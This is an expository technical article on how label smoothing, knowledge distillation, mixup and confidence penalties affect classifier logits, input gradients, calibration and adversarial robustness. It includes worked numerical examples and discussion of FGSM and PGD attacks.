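# Soft-Label Training, Input Gradients and Robustness

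## Soft targets, overconfidence and input gradients

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually train it on hard labels (also called one-hot labels), which put probability 1 on one class and 0 on all the others. Soft-label training instead uses targets that spread the probability over several classes. Three common methods are label smoothing, which mixes the hard label with a uniform distribution; knowledge distillation, which copies the output of another model; and mixup, which averages pairs of training examples and their labels. Soft labels can make a model less confident in its answers, and some researchers have credited them with making models harder to fool through tiny, deliberate changes to the input. Evaluating that claim requires distinguishing how confident the model is, how steeply its output changes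 with the input, and how far the input lies from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

### One photograph through a classifier

Take a photograph of a cat and a classifier with three classes: cat, dog and lorry. The network computes one score per class. These scores are the logits; suppose they are 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for lorry. The softmax function turns logits $z_k$ into probabilities $p_k$:

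$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here the three exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would not change them. The logit margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. It is 2 for this photograph and zero on the decision boundary.

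The training loss measures how far these probabilities are from the target. It is usually cross-entropy, $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, where $q_k$ is the target probability of class $k$. With a hard label, only the cat term is nonzero, so the loss is $-\log 0.844$, or 0.170.

### Why the logits keep growing

The classifier already labels this photograph correctly, but doubling all three logits would reduce the loss to 0.021, and tripling them would reduce it to 0.0026. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, pointed out that no finite logits can reduce the loss on a hard label to zero; a model can only approach zero by pushing the correct logit far above the rest. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest for any photograph, so the decision boundary doesn't move while the loss on this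 one falls.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved where this leads for linear classifiers when a linear boundary can split the data without error. On such data, a step along a separating direction always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. Gradient descent therefore increases the norm of the weights without bound, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes late training as mostly growth in the norm, with a slow rotation of the direction.

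The theorem does not cover deep networks in which every layer is trained, but Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in one. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. By epoch 2,000 its training error was 0%. Over the next 2,000 epochs, the weight norm rose from 25.9 to 27.5 and the loss on held-out validation images rose from 1.01 to 1.18, while the validation error barely changed (8.92% to 8.9%). The network was becoming more confident, which increased the loss on the images it misclassified.

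The tendency towards a wide margin comes from gradient descent, not from any margin term in the loss. In the same paper, the optimiser Adam reached a different separator. The tendency is an example of implicit regularisation, a constraint on a property of the learned function that follows from the targets or the training procedure, with no explicit penalty on that property in the loss.

Confidence is the probability a model gives to its predicted class, and it is excessive only by comparison with accuracy. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right; if only 60 are, the model is overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, called the calibration error. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an average confidence close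 to its accuracy, whereas a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. They connect this to the arithmetic above, since a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower the loss by raising its confidence, but they do not claim that this is the cause. In one of their runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss was rising, so inflated confidence can accompany better classification.

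Other papers use "overconfident" more loosely. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) calls a network overconfident when it places all probability on one class in the training set, whether or not that class is correct.

### Three soft labels for the same photograph

The table compares the hard label for the cat with the soft labels that replace it. The teacher's logits (5 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for lorry) are invented.

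| Target | Cat | Dog | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Teacher's output, temperature 1 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Teacher's output, temperature 4 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| Mixup with a photograph of a lorry, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

Label smoothing keeps a weight of 1 − ε on the hard label and spreads ε evenly over all the classes, including the correct one, so every cat photograph gets the same target. With ε = 0.1, tripling the example logits (3, 1, 0) raises the cross-entropy from 0.34 to 0.50 instead of lowering it.

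In knowledge distillation, the target depends on the image. A trained model, the teacher, processes the image, and a second model, the student, learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Trained networks tend to give very peaked outputs, so *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) divides the teacher's logits by a temperature above 1 before the softmax, which flattens the probabilities. The student's training loss can also include a term for the hard label. The teacher's probabilities in the dog and lorry columns show that this cat looks a little like a dog and hardly at all like a lorry. Pereyra and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW, for which a network that gives "Audi" a probability of one in a thousand and "carrot" one in a billion is plainly better than a network with the two swapped. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) suggests that high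 probabilities on several classes may also mean that the image lies near the boundary between them. Label smoothing is a limiting case of distillation. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) treats it as distillation from a teacher that gives every class equal probability whatever the input.

Mixup changes the input as well as the label. In *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017), the training program draws two examples at random, averages them pixel by pixel with weights λ and 1 − λ, and averages their hard labels with the same weights. The model in the example has to give 0.7 to cat when the input is a blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% lorry photograph, but never when it is the clean cat photograph.

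None of these targets specifies how steep the model should be. Szegedy and colleagues showed that the label smoothing loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary cross-entropy and a cross-entropy against the uniform distribution, so label smoothing explicitly penalises confidence. If it also makes the model flatter, that effect is implicit regularisation.

### Input gradients

An input gradient measures steepness by giving, for each pixel value, the rate at which some output changes as that value rises. Training uses a different gradient, the one with respect to the weights, and researchers do not always make clear which they mean. For instance, Pereyra and colleagues found smaller gradient norms with label smoothing, but they tracked these norms over the course of training, so they are probably norms of weight gradients. If so, they are not evidence about steepness with respect to the input.

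The input gradients of the loss, a logit and a probability can give conflicting results. Compare the classifier above with a copy whose logits are all three times as large, and suppose that one small step in pixel space lowers the original's cat logit by 0.1 and raises its dog logit by 0.1.

| | Original | Logits tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for cat, dog, lorry | 3, 1, 0 | 9, 3, 0 |
| Probability of cat | 0.844 | 0.997 |
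| Change in logit margin per step | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Change in probability of cat, first step | −0.024 | −0.002 |
| Change in loss, first step | +0.029 | +0.002 |
| Steps to the boundary, if the logits stay linear | 10 | 10 |

The input gradients of the copy's logits are three times as large as the original's. The gradients of its probability and loss are less than a tenth as large, because its softmax is nearly saturated. The two models are equally easy to fool, since each reaches the decision boundary in ten steps.

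Logit gradients are also ambiguous. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) notes that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss. The gradient of the logit margin avoids this problem because the added function cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. The phrase "input gradient" alone therefore doesn't specify which gradient is meant. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, use it for gradients of logits, while Zhang and colleagues refer in one place to gradients "of the model" and in another to gradients of the loss.

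### Attacks and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model misclassifies it. In the best-known case, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, a change too faint to notice makes a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

The budget sets how large the change may be and which norm measures it. Under the maximum norm ($\ell_\infty$), no pixel value may move by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$), ε limits the length of the whole change, so a few pixels may move a lot if the others hardly move. This ε is unrelated to the ε of label smoothing. Its value depends on the pixel scale, so 4 on a scale from 0 to 255 is about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

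The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and moves every pixel value by ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$$

If the loss were exactly linear in the input, this would be the most damaging change the budget allows, and it would raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Imperceptible changes can be enough because their effects add up across many input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a linear score gives them weights with an average absolute value of 0.01, changing each value by 0.007 can shift the score by more than 10. Goodfellow and colleagues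 tried the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They defend this large budget by arguing that the digits are nearly pure black and white. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Real networks are not linear, so one large step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest or best perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient and, if the image has left the budget, projects it back to the nearest permitted point. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) adds random starting points inside the budget, as many as 100,000 per image in one experiment. It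 argues from such experiments that a model that withstands PGD should also withstand other attacks that rely on gradients alone, though this evidence is empirical and does not guarantee it. Robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that a model still classifies correctly, depends on the attack and budget used. It can overstate a model's robustness when there is gradient masking, meaning that gradients mislead the attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

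### From soft labels to robustness in four links

Label smoothing and distillation were introduced for purposes other than defence. In 2015, Szegedy and colleagues used smoothing to improve accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and gained about 0.2 percentage points. Distillation was mainly a way to pass what a large model has learned to a smaller one. That same year, *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) used a teacher's soft labels to defend against attacks. When Zhang and colleagues introduced mixup two years later, they presented robustness to adversarial examples as one of its benefits.

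The reasoning behind such claims runs as a chain:

1. Soft labels limit the logits.
2. Limited logits mean smaller input gradients.
3. Smaller input gradients mean a smoother function.
4. A smoother function is harder to fool.

Each link needs its own test, because each can fail while the others hold.

The argument that soft targets limit the logits holds for label smoothing, where every class has a positive target and a probability near zero gives a high loss. It does not apply to distillation without changes. A student that matches its teacher perfectly at temperature 4 has the teacher's logit differences, however large those are, so its output at temperature 1 is as peaked as the teacher's.

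Small logits do not guarantee small gradients either. The function sin(100x) stays between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches 100. The tripled classifier in the table also shows that larger logits can occur with a smaller loss gradient, so whether the claim is true may depend on which gradient is meant.

"Smoother" usually means having a smaller Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in output per unit of change in input between any two points. For a differentiable function with a single output and a convex domain, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, equate this constant with the largest gradient norm anywhere in the domain. Small gradients at the test images don't limit how large gradients can be elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found smaller gradient norms with mixup at points between pairs of training images, which is better evidence but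 still covers only a sample of points.

How hard a network is to fool depends on its logit margin relative to how quickly that margin can change. If the margin at an image is m and can change by at most K per unit of distance, then no perturbation shorter than m/K changes the predicted class. Soft labels that shrink m and K in proportion leave this bound unchanged. The mixup results show how much measured robustness can depend on the attack. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4 per pixel and full access to the model, Zhang and colleagues report that FGSM produced an error of 90.7% on an ordinarily trained network and 75.2% on one trained with mixup. When they ran the attack in ten steps, the errors were 99.9% and 99.6%. The mixup network did slightly worse under the ten-step attack on top-5 error, which counts a prediction as wrong only if the correct class is not among the model's five best guesses,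 at 95.8% against 93.4%.

How the gradients become small may also matter. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compared ordinary networks, distilled networks and networks trained with a direct penalty on their input gradients. The penalised networks were relatively robust, but the distilled and ordinary networks were vulnerable.

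## What smoothed labels do to logits and gradients

Label smoothing gives every example of a class the same target, so it is easy to calculate where the logits end up at the training points. Its effect on input gradients is harder to establish because they depend on how the network behaves around and between those points, where the loss is not evaluated.

### The two factors of the loss gradient

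Since $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the target probabilities $q_k$ sum to 1, the cross-entropy in terms of the logits is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_k q_k z_k$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$ and that of the second is $q_k$, so the loss changes with each logit at the rate $p_k - q_k$. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, derive the same expression from the derivatives of the softmax. The chain rule extends it to the input:

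$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = J^\top (p - q) = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\, \nabla_x z_k$$

The matrix $J$ is the logit Jacobian. Its row $k$ is the input gradient of logit $k$, so $J$ measures how steeply the logits change with the input at $x$, and it does not depend on the label. The other factor, the residual $p - q$, is the prediction minus the target. Its entries sum to zero, so adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the loss gradient unchanged.

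For the cat photograph with logits 3, 1 and 0, the residual is (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042) with the hard label and (−0.090, 0.081, 0.009) with label smoothing at ε = 0.1. Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction to its residual, so both targets raise the cat logit, but the smoothed one raises it less. When the logits are three times as large, the hard-label residual shrinks to (−0.0026, 0.0025, 0.0001). The smoothed residual changes sign, to (0.064, −0.031, −0.033), so training lowers the cat logit.

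A small loss gradient can therefore come from a flat model or from a small residual. If a model fits its smoothed targets perfectly, so that $p = q$ at every training point, the input gradient of its training loss is exactly zero at those points, however steep its logits are. An input gradient of the loss is hard to interpret without knowing which target was used. The gradients below use the hard label unless stated otherwise.

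By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the probabilities is the softmax's Jacobian, $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, multiplied by $J$. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that a change in the logits changes the probabilities by at most half as much in every $\ell_p$ norm, and that no smaller constant works for all logits. Limiting the slopes of the logits therefore also limits the slopes of the probabilities. The converse fails because the probabilities can have small slopes when the softmax is saturated, however steep the logits are.

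### Where the logits stop growing

Substituting the smoothed target into the loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} + \epsilon\,(z_t - \bar z)$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of the correct class and $\bar z$ is the average of all $K$ logits. The hard-label term pushes the correct logit up with a force that fades as $p_t$ approaches 1. The added term pushes it down with a force that never fades. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the outcome as a compromise between two opposing terms, and they balance exactly where the prediction equals the target.

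With 10 classes and ε = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. A difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the gap settles at ln 91, or about 4.5. The general formula is

$$\text{gap} = \ln\left(1 + \frac{K(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}\right)$$

The smoothed loss at this optimum is 0.50, not 0, so a higher training loss under smoothing does not indicate a worse fit.

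Label smoothing also evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes. In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) use Jensen's inequality to show that, for a given probability of the correct class, the smoothed loss is lowest when the wrong classes share the remainder equally. The hard-label loss doesn't depend on how they share it. For a training image of a cat, a network that fits smoothed targets perfectly gives "dog" and "lorry" the same probability.

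Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, formalize the contrast with hard labels. They assume that identical inputs have identical labels and that the network can produce any logits at each training point. With hard labels, at least one optimal logit is then infinite, and if the data contain two or more classes and the inputs are bounded, the optimal logit function has no finite Lipschitz constant. With smoothed labels, the optimal logits are finite, up to an arbitrary constant added to all of them. (They divide the smoothing weight among the wrong classes only, so ε = 0.1 gives a gap of ln 81, about 4.4, between the correct logit and the others.) They add that an infinite Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself make a model vulnerable, because with hard labels this gap is infinite too.

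No actual training run gets that far, and rounding errors arise on the way. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied these errors in *Grokking or Glitching?*. In float32, the common 32-bit number format, the residual of the correct class rounds to exactly zero when its logit leads the others by more than about 16, while the wrong classes keep tiny positive residuals. Because the residuals no longer sum to zero, the weights of the last layer drift. According to their analysis, this drift reinforces itself until the averages of the weights and features grow exponentially. In some networks, this causes a sudden spike in the loss. Computing only the loss in 64-bit numbers removed the spikes. When the residual of the correct class rounds to zero, the input gradient of the loss also loses its largest term. Smoothed targets keep the logit gap well below 16. Even with 1,000 classes, ε = 0.1 gives a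 gap of about 9.1.

### Two classifiers on a line

The smallest useful example has one input, one weight and two training points. The point at $x = 1$ belongs to class 1 and the point at $x = -1$ to class 0. The model gives class 1 the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-wx}}$$

so the logit of class 1 exceeds that of class 0 by $wx$. For any positive $w$, the decision boundary is at $x = 0$.

With hard labels, $w$ grows forever, but slowly. Gradient descent from $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 1 takes about 22,000 steps to reach 10 and would take about 485 million to reach 20. Suppose training stops at $w = 10$. With smoothed labels, two classes and ε = 0.1, the target at $x = 1$ is 0.95, so the loss is lowest at $w = \ln 19$, about 2.94.

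The hard-label loss of a class 1 input is $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to $x$ is $-w(1-p)$, the slope of the logit multiplied by the residual. The table gives the absolute values of the gradients.

| | Hard labels, w = 10 | Smoothed labels, w = 2.94 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 1 at x = 1 | 0.99995 | 0.95 |
| Slope of the logit margin at every x | 10 | 2.94 |
| Loss gradient at x = 1 | 0.00045 | 0.147 |
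| Loss gradient at x = 0.1 | 2.69 | 1.26 |
| Probability gradient at x = 1 | 0.00045 | 0.140 |
| Probability gradient at x = 0.1 | 1.97 | 0.72 |
| Distance from x = 1 to the boundary | 1 | 1 |

On the clean input, the smoothed model's loss is more than 300 times as steep as the hard-label model's. An attacker with a budget of 0.9 can move the input to $x = 0.1$, where the hard-label model's loss is about twice as steep as the smoothed model's. The order switches at roughly $x = 0.22$, so gradients measured on clean data and on strongly perturbed data will rank the two models in opposite orders.

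Neither ranking reflects how hard the models are to fool, since an attacker has to move the input by 1 to change either model's prediction. Smoothing divides both the slope of the logit margin and the margin at $x = 1$ by 3.4. If the measurement used the smoothed target, the smoothed model's loss gradient at $x = 1$ would be exactly zero, but the boundary would still be in the same place.

A common argument for smoothing is that it reduces the difference between the input gradients of the correct logit and its rival. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) makes this argument and illustrates the effect with one-layer linear classifiers trained on MNIST. The smaller difference helps only if the logit gap doesn't shrink in proportion, because otherwise the two reductions cancel.

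### Slopes between the training points

A single weight fixes both the values and the slopes in this example, but a deep network can vary them far more independently. If a 10-class network fits its smoothed targets perfectly at ε = 0.1, its cat logit minus its dog logit is 4.51 at a training image of a cat and −4.51 at one of a dog. If the two images are a distance $d$ apart, the slope of this difference must have a magnitude of at least 9.02/$d$ somewhere on the line between them.

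The targets set this minimum slope but no maximum. Between the two images, the logits could change gradually, or they could stay level and then drop sharply, and the training loss would be the same. The drop could be halfway between the images or right next to the cat image. With hard labels, the minimum slope keeps rising as the logits grow. Smoothing removes that cause of steepness, but the slope can still be steep.

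Struppek and colleagues produced both patterns in a small three-layer network trained on two-dimensional points in three classes. With hard labels, the network was highly confident almost everywhere. With a smoothing factor of 0.05, it was highly confident only near the training data. They also tried a factor of −0.05, which sets the target for the correct class above 1, so training always pushes that class's logit higher. The resulting network was very confident everywhere except at the decision boundaries.

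Kanai and colleagues bounded the logits another way, by passing them through tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, and multiplying the result by a constant. This guarantees small logits, but with hard labels the optimal inputs to the tanh are still infinite. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, networks with small logits remained vulnerable to PGD when the inputs to the tanh were large.

Ko, Yi and Yun (2022), in *A Gift from Label Smoothing*, nevertheless argue that smoothing implicitly penalises the Jacobian. They treat the network as a feature extractor $h(x)$ followed by a fixed linear layer, split the smoothed loss into the hard-label loss and a penalty, and prove that $h = 0$ minimises the penalty. Their second theorem assumes that $h$ is zero at all $N$ training points, that the inputs come from a bounded region, and that each feature has bounded curvature, meaning its gradient can change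 only at a limited rate. If a feature is zero at two neighbouring points, its slope along the line joining them must be zero somewhere between them. Bounded curvature then keeps that slope small at the training points if they are close together. As $N$ grows, neighbours get closer and, according to the theorem, the Jacobian at the training points tends to zero.

The theorem's conditions are far from those of a trained classifier. If $h$ is zero at every training point, the network gives every class the same probability, because the last layer has no bias term. That minimises the penalty alone, but minimising the full smoothed loss requires the correct logit to exceed the others by 4.5. The theorem also requires dense data, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images in a 3,072-dimensional space.

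The proof also wrongly takes the whole gradient to be zero at the intermediate point. The mean value theorem, on which it relies, gives this only for the component along the line between the neighbours. Suppose that all the training points lie on a flat sheet and that a feature equals 100 times the height above it. The feature is zero at every training point and has no curvature, but its slope is 100 in the direction perpendicular to the sheet, and an adversarial perturbation can move a point off the sheet.

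A weaker version of the argument still holds. Smoothed targets require the same logits at every training image of a class. If curvature is bounded, the logits should therefore be nearly flat along the lines between close neighbours of that class, and the required change has to happen between classes. Such a network would have small logit gradients at its training images, but we could infer little from them about where its boundary lies.

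Measurements are stronger evidence than the theorem that smoothing flattens trained networks. Ko and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found that the norms of the last features before the classifier, and of their Jacobian, fell towards zero as the smoothing factor rose. The slopes of the logits also depend on the weights of the last layer, which this Jacobian leaves out. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) reports the input gradients of the logits for networks trained on images with added Gaussian noise. More smoothing made these gradients smaller and more similar in direction. Both changes reduce the slope of the logit margin, since that slope is the difference between two logit gradients.

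The same experiments included logit squeezing, which penalizes the squared size of the logits. With noisy training images, logit squeezing reduced the gradients while the logit gap grew. Label smoothing did not increase the gap, so its smaller gradients alone don't show that it made the networks harder to fool.

### From a maximum margin to a cluster

Smoothing can move the decision boundary of a linear classifier with more than one input. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) analyses linear classifiers trained with any convex penalty on the logits, including label smoothing. Soudry and colleagues proved that with hard labels and separable data, gradient descent turns the weights towards the maximum-margin separator. With a logit penalty, the loss of each example has its minimum at a finite logit, and training pushes every example towards that value.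 A linear model usually can't place them all there, so training clusters them as tightly as possible.

Beck and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data or when each example's loss is quadratic, the best weight direction minimises the standard deviation of the logits relative to their mean. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that maximises the distance between the class means relative to the spread within the classes.

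An invented example with four points shows how label smoothing can reduce robustness. Two cats are at (1, 0) and (3, 2), and two dogs are at (−1, 0) and (−3, −2). The maximum-margin boundary is the vertical axis, which is 1 from the nearer point of each class and 3 from the other. To match smoothed targets with ε = 0.1, a classifier needs a logit margin of 2.94 at all four points. The only linear classifier that achieves this has the logit difference $2.94(x_1 - x_2)$, and its boundary is the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$. Smoothing has capped the classifier's confidence, but every point is now closer to the boundary, at a distance of 0.71.

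The maximum-margin boundary is already as far as possible from its nearest training point, but a boundary with a different direction may still classify new data better. Beck and colleagues consider data in which one input direction contains information about the class and the others contain only noise. In the limit of large data sets, and with no noise along the informative direction, logit regularisation halves the number of training examples needed to generalise, from two per input dimension to one.

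In their experiments on data with heavier tails than a Gaussian, the direction of the weights changed sharply when they introduced the penalty, then changed little as they strengthened it. The norm of the weights, which affects confidence but not accuracy, kept changing. These experiments use a squared-logit penalty, not label smoothing. The theory covers linear classifiers, so it can describe the last layer of a deep network with fixed features, but not the Jacobian of the layers below.

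### The confidence penalty

Pereyra and colleagues keep the hard label and penalise confidence directly. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_t - \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely, so a positive β rewards less peaked predictions.

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty differ in the direction of a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and depends on their order. Apart from constants and the weighting of the terms, label smoothing adds $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\|p)$ to the loss and the confidence penalty adds $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|u)$, where $p$ is the prediction and $u$ is the uniform distribution. (The paper's formula for smoothing has a minus sign before the divergence, but its text correctly describes the term as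 added.) The first divergence grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero, while the second never exceeds ln $K$.

Despite that ceiling, the confidence penalty also gives finite logits. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero, with the wrong classes equal, yields a simple condition:

$$p_t \times \text{gap} = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

With 10 classes and β = 0.1, the gap is about 10 and the correct class gets a probability of 0.9996. With β = 1, the gap is 2.1 and the probability is 0.48. Equal values of β and ε thus give very different gaps. A β of about 0.24 would match the gap of 4.5 that ε = 0.1 produces.

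Label smoothing and the confidence penalty also affect unlikely classes differently. Label smoothing pulls the probability of every wrong class towards ε/$K$, however unlikely the class is. The confidence penalty acts through the entropy, whose derivative with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k(-\log p_k - H)$. This derivative vanishes as $p_k$ approaches zero, so the penalty does much less to raise the probability of a very unlikely class, such as "carrot" for an image of a BMW.

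Neither method was consistently more accurate. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, Pereyra and colleagues report an error of 7.04% with dropout (a method that randomly switches off units in training). Adding label smoothing reduced the error to 6.89%, and adding the confidence penalty instead reduced it to 6.77%. The penalty gave no improvement when they trained with augmentation. It was clearly better than smoothing at predicting the next word in text, while smoothing was slightly better on the TIMIT speech corpus, with an error of 21.6% against 22.0%. They also describe a variant that applies the penalty only when the entropy falls below a threshold, so that it doesn't affect the early part of training. This variant seemed to converge faster, but it adds another setting to tune.

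### Choosing ε

The effect of ε depends on the number of classes. The table shows the logit gap at which the smoothed loss is lowest.

| ε | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.66 | 5.25 | 7.55 | 9.85 |
| 0.1 | 2.94 | 4.51 | 6.80 | 9.11 |
| 0.2 | 2.20 | 3.71 | 5.99 | 8.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 2.40 | 4.62 | 6.91 |

The same smoothing value ε limits the logits less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.1, going from 10 classes to 1,000 doubles the gap between the correct class's logit and the others, which is a larger change than raising ε from 0.05 to 0.5 makes with 10 classes.

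A smoothing value of 0.1 is a reasonable starting point for accuracy. Pereyra and colleagues searched values from 0.05 to at least 0.4 on several tasks, and 0.1 worked best for MNIST, CIFAR-10, word prediction and translation. On TIMIT, they searched up to 0.8, and 0.2 worked best. Guo, Ross and colleagues use 0.05 by default.

The exact value of ε may affect accuracy less than confidence. Struppek and colleagues trained a 152-layer network to recognise 530 people. Test accuracy was 94.9% with hard labels, 97.4% at ε = 0.1, 97.2% at 0.2 and 97.0% at 0.3, while calibration error rose at every step, from 0.06 to 0.32. Beck and colleagues predict this pattern for linear classifiers, where the strength of the penalty mainly sets the scale of the logits.

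In practice, a developer can compare ε values of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on validation data and, if accuracy is about equal, choose the best-calibrated model. The developer may also want to check whether the software spreads ε over all the classes or only the wrong ones, especially when there are few classes. With two classes and ε = 0.1, the correct class has a target of 0.95 under the first convention and 0.9 under the second.

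The loss gradient on clean inputs is a poor measure of the effect of ε. In the one-dimensional example, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.2 increases that gradient at $x = 1$ from 0.092 to 0.220, even though the slope of the logit margin falls from 3.66 to 2.20 and the decision boundary stays at zero.

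## Training a student on a teacher's probabilities

Unlike label smoothing, knowledge distillation gives each photograph its own target, so the student can learn what the labels leave out, such as which cats look like dogs. The student's confidence depends largely on the teacher's logits, not on a smoothing value that the developer sets.

### The procedure

1. Train a teacher or choose an existing one. It can be a single large network or an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions the developer averages.
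2. Choose a temperature T above 1.
3. Run the teacher on a set of inputs, divide its logits by T and apply the softmax. These inputs can be the original training set or unlabelled data, since the teacher supplies the targets.
4. Train the student to match the targets, dividing its logits by the same T. If the inputs have labels, add a loss for the hard label at temperature 1.
5. Deploy the student at temperature 1.

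With both losses, the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\, p^{(1)}) + \lambda\, T^2\, \mathrm{CE}(q^{(T)},\, p^{(T)})$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, $y$ is the hard label, and $q^{(T)}$ and $p^{(T)}$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* generally got the best results with a much smaller weight on the hard-label loss. A small student usually can't match its teacher exactly, and the hard label makes its errors lean towards the correct answer.

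The best temperature depends on the size of the student. In the same paper's MNIST experiments, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. A larger network made 67 test errors. An 800-unit network made 146 when it learned from hard labels alone and 74 when it also matched the larger network's outputs at temperature 20.

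The deployment temperature affects confidence but not accuracy, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which class has the highest one. Developers can tune this temperature on validation data if the student is badly calibrated. Defensive distillation, the variant in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trains both the teacher and the student at the high temperature.

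### Why the soft loss has a factor of T²

The gradient of the soft loss with respect to the student's logit $z_k$, before multiplying by T², is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(p_k^{(T)} - q_k^{(T)}\right)$$

The chain rule produces the factor 1/T, because the softmax receives $z_k/T$. At high temperatures, the difference in brackets also shrinks in proportion to 1/T, because both distributions approach the uniform one. The gradient therefore falls roughly as 1/T², and multiplying the loss by T² compensates.

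The table shows the gradients for the teacher from the earlier example, with logits 5, 3 and −1, and a student with logits 3, 1 and 0.

| | Cat | Dog | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probabilities, T = 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Gradient of soft loss, T = 1 | −0.035 | −0.005 | 0.040 |
| Student's probabilities, T = 4 | 0.481 | 0.292 | 0.227 |
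| Teacher's probabilities, T = 4 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| Gradient of soft loss, T = 4 | −0.016 | −0.010 | 0.026 |
| The same, multiplied by 16 | −0.262 | −0.159 | 0.421 |
| Gradient of hard-label loss | −0.156 | 0.114 | 0.042 |

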